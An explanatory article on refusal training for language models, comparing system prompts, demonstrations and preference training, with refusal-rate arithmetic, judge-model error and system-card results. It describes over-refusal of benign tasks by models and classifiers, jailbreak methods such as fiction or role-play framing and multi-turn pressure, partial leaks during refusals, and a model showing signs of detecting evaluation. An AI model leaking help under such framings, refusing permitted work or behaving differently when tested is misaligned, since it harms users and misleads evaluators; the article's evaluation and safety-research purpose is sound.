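# Teaching language models to refuse harmful requests: system prompts, demonstrations and preference training compared

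## What refusal training has to achieve, and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Most people use these chatbots for ordinary work, but a few ask for help with fraud, malware or more serious harms. Developers want the model to refuse those requests and still answer the others. They can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, train it on examples of good refusals, or train it on judgements about which of two answers is better.

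Strictly speaking, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

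This procedure treats refusals like any other text. A model refuses when a string of tokens such as "I can't help with that" has become the likely continuation. Refusal is also probabilistic, so the same model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given a question about gardening, it may answer, or it may continue with four more gardening questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant model by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable it considers each possible next piece of text. A system prompt instructs the model without changing its weights. It is text that the developer, or a company building on the developer's model (the operator), places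 before the conversation.

A system prompt adds words to the input, to the right of the bar in the formula above, which shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate refusal demonstrations, each of which pairs a harmful request with the answer the model should give. Training raises the probability of that answer token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Its two main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to score answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no scoring model.

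Three requests serve as examples throughout. The first, "Write an email that tricks an old man into giving me his bank password," is plainly harmful. The second, "How do I kill weeds?", is harmless but shares the word "kill" with many requests that a model should refuse. The third, "How much paracetamol in a day is dangerous?", is sensitive but legitimate. Most people who ask it want to treat a headache safely, though a few may be thinking of harming themselves. A good answer gives the limit, warns that an overdose can destroy the liver, and says where to get help. A model that refuses all three gets two wrong, but it would still score perfectly on a test containing only phishing requests.

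### Two refusal rates

Measuring refusal therefore takes two numbers. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, write them as H and B:

- H, the harmful-request refusal rate, is P(refusal | harmful request).
- B, the benign refusal rate, is P(refusal | harmless request). Another name for it is over-refusal.

The ideal is H at 100% and B at zero. One model is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both rates and strictly better on one, and in many comparisons neither model meets that condition. A model with H at 95% and B at 20% refuses more requests for phishing emails than a model at 88% and 8%, but it also refuses more questions from people with headaches. Which model is preferable depends on how serious each kind of error is for the operator. Zbib and colleagues suggest that a high H may be the priority for a moderation service,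 while an assistant for sensitive but harmless questions may need a low B.

Neither rate takes account of how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 1% of them, 100 in all, are harmful. With H at 90% the model refuses 90 of these and lets 10 through. With B at 15% it also refuses 1,485 of the 9,900 harmless requests. That makes 1,575 refusals, of which 90 are right, or 5.7%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful,

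share of refusals that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)B).

Raising H to 100% lifts the share only to 6.3%, while cutting B to 1% with H unchanged lifts it to 48%. On a general-purpose assistant, a small change in B therefore affects far more people than a small change in H, although any one of the ten missed requests may do more damage than hundreds of needless refusals.

The arithmetic in this example needs the value of B for the requests the model actually receives. Testers usually measure B on harmless requests that they picked because they look dangerous, and a model that refuses 15% of those will probably refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

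H has a different weakness, because an answer that is not a refusal need not be harmful. Zbib and colleagues had two annotators sort a blinded sample of 300 responses by content. Among the responses to harmful prompts, 44 were not effective refusals. Twenty-five of these were harmful or enabling. Nine were mixed or leaky, as when a model says it won't write the phishing email and then supplies a template "for awareness training". Six were confused or irrelevant, and four were safe redirections, such as an explanation of how to recognise a scam. Harmful or enabling answers therefore made up 57% of the non-refusals, though with only 44 cases the uncertainty range is roughly 42% to 70%. A weak model can have a low H partly because it fails to understand the question.

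Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that get a harmful answer. On the same set of requests, it will usually be lower than 100% minus H because it excludes confused answers and redirections. The size of the gap depends on whether partial leaks count as harmful answers. In the audit above, 25 of the 44 count as successes for the attacker, or 34 if partial leaks are included.

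The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and a model may refuse some requests no matter how often they are repeated. Even so, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

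### What the tests contain

The simplest test sends the model a list of undisguised harmful requests, each as a single message. This measures only H, so careful testers add harmless requests. Anthropic (2026), in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, describes one such test on elections, with 600 requests modelled on real use. Half are harmful, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and half are legitimate questions that the model should answer.

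Some test sets consist mainly of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts of the "kill weeds" type and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless look-alikes and a subset of about 1,000 that were hard for strong models. A model that refuses based on vocabulary will do badly on both. Neither covers the paracetamol question very well, because its words and topic are both sensitive and the right response is a careful answer. Testing that kind of case takes someone who knows the subject and can say what a careful answer includes.

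Jailbreaks are disguised requests that test whether a model still refuses when someone tries to get round its refusals. The attacker may present a request for a phishing email as a scene in a novel, or spread it over several innocent-looking messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests. The first uses a fixed list of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, which attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which gives some check on whether the model has only learned to recognise familiar tricks. In the second test, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its next message. OpenAI scores the worst case, so if the attacker has n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

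In live red-teaming, people, or models acting for them, talk to the system without a fixed list of prompts and try whatever they think might make it comply with a harmful request. Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2022 to compare four types of model. It can find failures that nobody anticipated, but the results depend heavily on who is attacking and for how long, so scores from different teams are hard to compare.

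### Sampling error and unreliable judges

Any measured rate comes from a finite list of prompts, and another list would have given a somewhat different number. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range for the true rate that behaves sensibly even near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate r on n prompts, the 95% interval has its centre at (r + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96, and its half-width is

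z / (1 + z²/n) × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ).

When n is large, the half-width is close to z√(r(1 − r)/n). Zbib and colleagues tested on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts, so the half-width was about 1.5 points for an H near 90% and under one point for B. Few tests are that large, and quadrupling the number of prompts only halves the half-width.

Labelling is a second source of error. Reading 12,000 answers by hand for every version of a model would take too long, so testers use a judge model, which labels each answer as a refusal or not, or as harmful or acceptable. The judge makes mistakes, and adding more prompts does not remove them.

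In the 300-response audit, the judge was Qwen3Guard, a small model built for safety classification, and it agreed with the final human labels 88.7% of the time. Aya Expanse 32B, a larger general-purpose model, reached 91.0%, but 300 responses were too few to establish which was more accurate. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 89.0% of responses. Their kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance, was 0.78. The judge therefore disagreed with the final human labels about as often as the annotators disagreed with each other, and some of its apparent errors probably reflect real ambiguity about what counts as a refusal.

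An error rate of 11% can still distort a score badly. Take a judge that is wrong 11% of the time in both directions. It would report

measured rate = 0.89 × true rate + 0.11 × (1 − true rate).

A true H of 90% would be measured as 81%, and a true B of 15% as 23%. These shifts are several times larger than the sampling margins. A judge that erred as evenly as the formula assumes could never report an H above 89%, but Qwen3Guard reported more than 92% for some models, so the audited judge's mistakes must be more common on some kinds of answer than on others. This makes them harder to correct for, because the correction has to come from human labels on answers similar to those in the test.

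The judge's errors also vary with the type of text. Qwen3Guard's accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 95.0% on Standard Arabic, two dialects and deliberately noisy text, but fell to 77.5% on Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters. A drop in measured refusal on Arabizi could therefore come partly from the judge. A judge might also favour models from its own family. Accuracy was 86.7% on answers from Qwen models and 90.0% on the rest, but the interval for that gap runs from −3.3 to 10.3 points, so the audit can't establish whether there is a bias.

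### Scores of current frontier models

The leading developers publish a system card for each major release that reports how the model did on their tests, often with headline measures other than H. OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that its policies allow. Anthropic often reports a harmless response rate. An explanation of how to spot a scam email can pass under either measure even though it is not a refusal, so these figures are not comparable with an H reported elsewhere.

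The newest models score close to the maximum on plain requests. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300. With no failures in 300 harmful requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, by the Wilson interval. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from September, gave harmless answers to 95.64% of single messages that could reinforce disordered eating, such as requests for a calorie target below safe levels, when tested without a system prompt. It refused none of the benign questions on nutrition, body image and recovery. This topic is closer to the paracetamol question than to the phishing email, and the results suggest that occasional answers that go too far are now a bigger problem there than needless refusals.

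Refusal rates drop when the model can take actions. Anthropic asked its models, working as coding agents, to carry out 61 cybersecurity requests that violate its usage policy, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. In a separate test, it gave them control of a computer and asked them to do 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and collecting people's data without permission. Both tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

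| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

If the 610 coding runs were independent, the margin of error on the 84.3% figure would be about 3 points either way. But ten runs of the same request tend to give similar results, and if they were always identical, the effective sample would be 61 requests and the margin about 9 points. With margins this wide, the ranking of the four newer models is weak evidence of real differences between them. The jump from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance because it is large on both tests.

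The model made that jump while also helping with more legitimate requests. Anthropic paired the coding test with 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as checking a website for weaknesses, and the share that the model assisted with rose from 88.7% to 98.9%. The two measures do not always improve together. In similar coding tests of two earlier models, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

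According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or load its answers with judgmental caveats. On disguised requests for cyberattack help, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to say how much of that gap is real progress. OpenAI notes that the prompts in its static jailbreak tests were designed to break earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. Selecting prompts this way will exaggerate the new model's improvement to some degree, even if it really is stronger. The multi-turn tests are better evidence, since OpenAI used attackers that it had kept out of training and that differed a good deal from the ones it trained against, and Astra improved on those tests too.

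Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from the model's card that OpenAI adjusted its refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing resistance to jailbreaks get worse. The biosecurity group SecureBio found a similar problem before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that ran without OpenAI's biological classifiers, the separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content. That variant rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, an updated variant refused every request on the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have shown how rarely the model itself refused.

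Classifiers can push B up in the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on top. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an earlier version, Fable 5, refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. The system flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to a different model partway through. The testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since loosened the filters somewhat. It reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, but accepts that the classifiers will still block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". The user gets no answer whether the model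 or a filter refused, but the difference matters to a developer choosing between training methods, because retraining the model won't change a filter that sits outside it.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

When every recent model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer rank them, show whether a change in training helped, or reveal much about how they handle harder cases. OpenAI describes its standard safety tests as relatively saturated, so it built new ones from difficult conversations in real use, choosing cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Scores on the new tests are lower by design, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The new tests also reveal little about how often hard cases come up.

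Tests that use single messages also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. In Anthropic's multi-turn election test, another model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. When testers reached the models directly, Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of those conversations and Haiku 4.5 throughout 93%. In the claude.ai app, the figure for Haiku 4.5 was 87%. OpenAI runs a related test on self-harm and violence, in which the model typically has to infer the user's intention from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. The paracetamol question, for example, deserves an answer on its own but a very different one after ten messages about wanting to die, and a list of isolated prompts can't check whether the model responds to that difference.

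The last gap is that a model may refuse more carefully when it can tell it is being tested, in which case H on the benchmark overstates H in real use. Mowshowitz reports, again from OpenAI's card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. Closing this gap would take data from real use rather than more prompts of the same kind, and OpenAI says it continues to monitor these categories after launch.

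## Instructing the model through a system prompt

With a system prompt, the model samples its answer from P(answer | prompt, request) instead of P(answer | request), so the prompt affects the probability of every token. If the prompt tells the assistant not to help with fraud, the answer to the phishing request is more likely to start with "I can't", and a refusal is the most likely continuation after those words. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so removing it restores the original probabilities exactly.

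How a model responds to a prompt depends on its training. A base model continues the prompt as if it were the beginning of a document, so if the prompt contains a few conversations in which a polite assistant answers questions, the model will probably produce more of the same. An assistant model has also been trained to follow instructions, so a developer can state the rule directly. Prompting an assistant model therefore relies on a good deal of fine-tuning that somebody else has done.

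A toy calculation shows how a prompt can help and hurt at the same time. Suppose a sentence urging caution multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor k for every request:

odds of refusal with the prompt = k × odds of refusal without it.

Suppose a system prompt multiplies the odds of refusal by k = 19 for every request. If the model used to refuse a harmful request half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and it now refuses 95% of the time. If it used to refuse a harmless request 1% of the time, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, and it now refuses 16% of the time. Real prompts don't affect all requests this uniformly, but vaguer prompts are likely to come closer to doing so. A good prompt needs a large k for the phishing email and a k near 1 for the request about weeds, so it has to help the model tell them apart.

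The method needs a written policy and a test set, but no training examples. The policy sets out what the model should refuse, what it should answer and how. The test set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without them, a developer can keep adding warnings and not notice that the model has stopped answering harmless questions, such as those from gardeners. Holding back some test requests is also useful, because after ten rewrites to fix failures on the same 200 requests, the prompt will suit those 200, and only new requests can show how well it works on others. Each rewrite takes minutes and is easy to undo, which is a large practical advantage over training.

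### Ways of writing one

The shortest option is a general statement. A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment and safety used a four-sentence statement that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, to follow instructions when that was safe, and otherwise to refuse briefly and suggest an alternative. A statement like this takes almost no effort to write and seldom contradicts itself. But it doesn't define "unsafe", so the model has to work out whether the paracetamol question counts as unsafe.

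The second prompt in the same experiment consisted of eight principles. These included putting harm avoidance ahead of helpfulness, asking a question when the user's intention was unclear, and refusing politely with a reason. Principles can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, but they can also conflict, and a principle that puts harmlessness first favours refusal in close cases.

The third prompt had about thirty lines of rules under headings such as privacy and refusals. One rule was to refuse only the unsafe part of a mixed request and help with the rest. Another was to answer medical questions with general information and strong disclaimers. Rules are easier to check than principles because a developer can write test requests for each line and edit the line that fails. But a badly written rule fails every time it applies. Under the medical rule, someone with a headache who asked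 about paracetamol would probably get an answer, but the maximum dose might be hard to find among the disclaimers. A narrower rule could require the model to state the maximum adult dose first, mention liver damage, and ask about the person's safety if anything in the conversation suggests self-harm.

A prompt can also contain worked examples, which are sample requests with good answers. A sample answer about paracetamol shows the right tone and amount of detail, which are hard to describe in a rule. However, examples are long, and the model may copy their accidental features, such as the same apology at the start of every refusal. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so examples are almost the only option, which is why researchers began with them.

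### Prompting base models in 2021

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted base models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with 14 invented conversations totalling 4,600 words. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before any of the tests existed. The assistant in them was always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations contained a dangerous request, so the assistant never refused one.

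The prompt still improved scores on harmlessness, and larger models did better with it. The researchers also noticed that prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour in conversation. They attribute this to large models being better at inferring a whole character from a few examples. An assistant as courteous as the one in the prompt would presumably not help with bank fraud, and a model that has read enough text about such people can infer this.

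These scores are not refusal rates. The harmlessness test had about fifty items, each offering two ready-made answers to a question, and the model "chose" the answer a whose probability the question q raised more, measured by

log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ].

Dividing by P(a) keeps an answer from scoring higher just because it is short or common. A model can pass such an item by scoring the refusal above the harmful answer, yet still generate a harmful answer when it writes its own. Fifty items is also a small sample.

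A second test, unlike the first, used text that the models wrote. Askell and colleagues gave them 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Larger models produced more toxic text when they had no prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic openings the reduction grew with model size but became large only at around 12 billion weights. The detector has known biases, and methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity had achieved much bigger drops, so the researchers presented prompting as a baseline.

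The prompt's effect on ability also depended on model size. On two sets of programming problems, the small models did worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt. Prompt length also seemed to matter, as people who compared the models' answers liked them less when the prompt contained one conversation instead of 14.

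Prompting a model with a text has a different effect from fine-tuning it on that text. A prompt gives the model information about its current situation, while fine-tuning changes its predictions about text in general. The paper illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list won't predict 64 from an empty prompt, but it will have learned that lists of numbers are common and will continue one once a prompt starts it. A developer who wants the prompt's behaviour without its length can use context distillation, which trains the model to act without the prompt as it did with it.

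### Prompts compared with safety training

The Harvard experiment tested whether a prompt could replace safety training in a modern assistant model. It used two small models with about 8 billion weights each. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and had little safety training. RealSafe-R1-8B learned from the same larger model and then had extra training to refuse harmful requests.

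Each model ran with no system prompt, with each of the three prompts described above, and with every combination of them, which makes eight configurations per model. A run had 500 items:

- 150 harmless look-alikes from the main OR-Bench set
- 50 harmless look-alikes from its hard subset, such as a request for a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter
- 200 harmful requests from its toxic subset
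- 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning

The student ran everything three times with fresh samples.

Every prompt greatly increased the share of harmful requests that the DeepSeek model refused, and suitable prompts brought it within 5% of the safety-trained model, RealSafe. The prompted model refused about half as many of the hard look-alikes as RealSafe, which refused 98–100% of them, and a tenth to a fifth as many of the ordinary ones. Prompts had much less effect on RealSafe's over-refusal. Compared with RealSafe, the prompted model was slightly worse on H and much better on B.

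It is unclear how far the result generalises. The first model was based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the second on Meta's Llama 3.1, so they differed in more than their safety training. RealSafe also refuses nearly every hard look-alike, which makes it easy to beat on over-refusal. A better-calibrated model would have been a harder test for the prompts. None of the test sets was built around jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show whether jailbreaks overcome a prompted refusal more easily than a trained one.

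The sample is large enough to support a tenfold difference in over-refusal but too small to rank the prompts closely, and the student did no significance tests. By the Wilson formula, a rate near 95% on 200 harmful requests has a margin of about 3 points either way, and a rate near 50% on 50 hard look-alikes has a margin of about 13. Three runs narrow these margins somewhat. The four-sentence prompt noticeably raised the DeepSeek model's over-refusal, and combinations that included it also tended to have high over-refusal. Neither principles nor rules were clearly better, because rules produced more refusals of both harmful requests and hard look-alikes.

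Both models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with the four-sentence prompt. The comparison of the two models' ability is unreliable because the DeepSeek model often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

Prompting did less well in a smaller trial with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a system prompt, these models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. GPT-4o and Claude refused the fewest hard look-alikes when given principles, while Gemini refused the fewest when given rules. The short prompt's tendency to cause over-refusal did not reappear in GPT-4o. So a developer can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work the same way on another.

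### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic's system cards provide much larger comparisons. For each recent model, they report results through the API that outside developers use, with no system prompt, and in the claude.ai app, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. The single-message tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that did not assist the harm. The self-harm test, like the multi-turn election test, uses a simulated user. Its score is the share of conversations that the model handled appropriately throughout.

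Anthropic gave these figures in September 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1. In each cell, the first number is without the prompt and the second is with it.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Benign requests refused | Self-harm conversations handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | 60% → 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 69% → 90% |
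| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 63% → 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 58% → 100% |

The Fable 5.1 row isolates the prompt's effect fairly well, because the model reasoned before answering in both settings and Anthropic left out its production safeguards. Harmful answers fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210, and refusals of benign requests rose from none to one in 294. Over 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, that would be about five fewer harmful answers and 34 more needless refusals. The number of needless refusals would be lower in practice, since Anthropic's benign requests are all on sensitive subjects. Still, the prompt increased refusals of both harmful and benign requests in all four models, as the toy calculation would suggest. It did so far more selectively than a constant k would.

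The self-harm figures have wide margins of error, about 14 points either way for Fable 5.1 without the prompt, as expected with roughly 50 conversations. The 34-point improvement is still much larger than these margins.

Fable 5 is the clearest example of a developer using the system prompt to repair a specific fault. In the model's June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5, which shares its core with Claude Mythos 5, handled 58% of the self-harm conversations well without the prompt, against 70% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The margins of error were 13 and 14 points, so the scores alone don't prove a decline. But Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and found that the model had got worse in specific ways. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which clinicians dispute as advice. It also more often diagnosed the user's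 distress as a condition the user had not mentioned. It sometimes supported people's reluctance to seek professional help, or agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, but about as often as Mythos Preview had.

Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt before release to address all four problems, and the score in the app was 96%. Suggestions of substitutes and unprompted diagnoses became less frequent, and support for avoiding help fell somewhat. The new prompt had less effect on agreement that self-harm works as a coping method, and Anthropic said it might have to address this in training. Three months later, Fable 5.1 also tended to agree that self-harm works. Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective even when the user does, and again reported only a partial improvement.

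The difference may arise because some faults are easier to recognise than others. A model can check whether it is about to recommend ice cubes or name a disorder. Unwanted agreement is harder to notice because it may be only half a sentence within a reply that tells someone their feelings make sense, which is usually good practice in such a conversation. An instruction would then have to separate agreement from reassurance, which the model's training has joined together.

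According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the updated prompt told the model not to suggest techniques that involve physical discomfort, not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, to be concise where appropriate, and to leave diagnosis to health professionals. For illegal drugs, Fable 5's prompt told the model to withhold doses, timing, routes of administration and combinations, even when the user presented the request as harm reduction, but still to give information that could save a life in the moment. Anthropic reports a significant improvement on single messages in the app. An answer about paracetamol, a legal painkiller, also needs limits on what it includes, but it should give the safe dose, because that is what most people need to know.

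A system prompt doesn't always help. On adversarial election conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference within the margin of error, and Opus 5 scored 91% both times. In the June card, the older Sonnet 4.6 handled 92% of child-safety conversations well without the prompt and only 85% with it. That gap is larger than the margins of error can easily explain, so either the prompt or some other setting in the app seems to have made the model handle these conversations worse.

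### Long conversations and conflicting instructions

A system prompt could lose influence over a long conversation for two reasons. The prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it becomes a smaller part of the model's input. The model's earlier answers also become examples to continue, so after one answer that goes slightly too far, another that goes further may fit the pattern.

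Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In one election test, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but in doing so it described how to put such a list together. The system prompt only partly mitigated these problems.

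The self-harm scores suggest, though, that the instructions don't simply lose their effect as a conversation goes on. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 already scored 99.30% on single messages about self-harm, so the prompt could add very little. In conversations of several messages, the prompt raised the score by 34 points. Anthropic grades the two tests differently, and the simulated conversations may be much shorter than some real ones, but at the lengths tested, the prompt appears to have been most useful in the longer exchanges, where any fading would have weakened it most.

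Users can also write instructions that conflict with the operator's. A user may say that the rules don't apply today, or ask for a phishing email and call it a prop for a play. In the Opus 5 tests, many failures came from requests that users described as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Fable 5.1 handled one such case well. When asked for a scene in a novel where a character makes a deceptive phone call about polling locations, it helped with the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well in a real call.

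A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as text preceding its answer, with markers showing where each came from. The probability formula gives neither priority, so developers have to train the model to rank them. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools such as web search. They then generated conversations with conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. When the instructions were compatible, they trained it to follow both. The trained model resisted attacks better, including kinds absent from the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

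This training makes the model follow its system prompt more reliably, whatever the prompt contains. That helps when an operator forbids assistance with fraud, but in principle it may also make the model more likely to assist when an operator demands it, unless training also sets limits that no system prompt can lift. Developers therefore also test models with harmful system prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other measures of alignment, including general resistance to misuse.

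The attacker and the operator can be the same person, since anyone with API access can write a system prompt. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan let attackers define the system prompt in a contest that paid people to get past Claude's cybersecurity safeguards. By June 5, 2026, the public part of the contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and produced two successful jailbreaks, both limited to specific, simpler tasks. Because the attackers controlled the system prompt, the protection had to come from the model's training and separate classifiers rather than from safety instructions in the prompt.

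### Missing and outdated prompts

This method fails most completely when the operator leaves the prompt out. A company that builds a companionship app on the Fable 5.1 API gets a model that, without the prompt, handled 60% of self-harm conversations well, unless the company writes comparable instructions or adds other safeguards. Anthropic urges developers to do so when users may be in distress, and gives similar advice for services that might be used by minors or by people who want to harm minors. To follow that advice, an operator has to work out which instructions matter and then test them on the kinds of requests its users make.

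This is one reason to measure a model both with and without the system prompt. In describing its work on users' well-being, Anthropic says it runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. Reporting only the score with the prompt would make the model look safer than it is for API developers who add no instructions of their own, while reporting only the score without it would understate the protection that users of the app get.

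Even a good system prompt needs updating. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared that prompt with the one for Fable 5 and found that Anthropic had cut back its instructions on lists and bullet points. Anthropic kept the rule that Claude should not use bullet points when it declines a task, on the grounds that the extra care makes the refusal easier to take. Breunig argues that the prompt has to change because the model's quirks and the product's design keep changing. An instruction that corrected one model's habit may be useless for its successor, or may overcorrect it.

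Changes to a prompt also complicate comparisons over time. In June, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Fable 5 in the app. In September it reported 99.54% for the same model, while benign refusals rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. The scores without the system prompt were identical in both reports. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations, but a revised prompt would also fit the pattern. Anyone reproducing a result therefore needs the exact prompt as well as the model's name.

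A system prompt can also hide a problem that remains in the weights. Fable 5's instructions on illegal drugs worked well in the app, but Fable 5.1 showed the same weakness when Anthropic tested it without a prompt. Drug questions accounted for most of the gap between its harmless response rate and that of Opus 5. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so some readers might judge them less harshly. But Fable 5.1 had plainly not learned the limits set in the old prompt, and Anthropic had already written in June that building those limits into training was a priority for future releases.

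## Fine-tuning on demonstrations of refusal

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests without a system prompt has to change the model's weights. The most direct way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusal demonstrations. The developer collects harmful requests, writes the answer the model should give to each, mixes these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers, and trains the model to reproduce the answers.

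Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, built their fine-tuning mixture from public data. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a set that Anthropic had collected by paying people to provoke harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote a safe answer to each, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. They added 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with model-written answers.

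The training took little compute. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They made four passes through the data in batches of 128, roughly 640 updates in total, on two graphics processors.

The ordinary examples preserve the model's general ability and also discourage it from refusing everything. A model trained only on refusals could reach a very low loss by refusing every request, including the question about weeds, because no example in its data would penalize that.

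### What the loss rewards

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For one demonstration it is

loss = − log P(token 1 | request) − log P(token 2 | request, token 1) − …

with one term for each token of the wanted answer. This is the negative logarithm of the product that gives the probability of a whole answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write it as an average over a combined set of ordinary and safety examples.

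Suppose the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability p of 0.05. With natural logarithms, that token adds 3.0 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 if p were 0.9. The correction to the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Training therefore makes the largest corrections to the scores of the least likely tokens.

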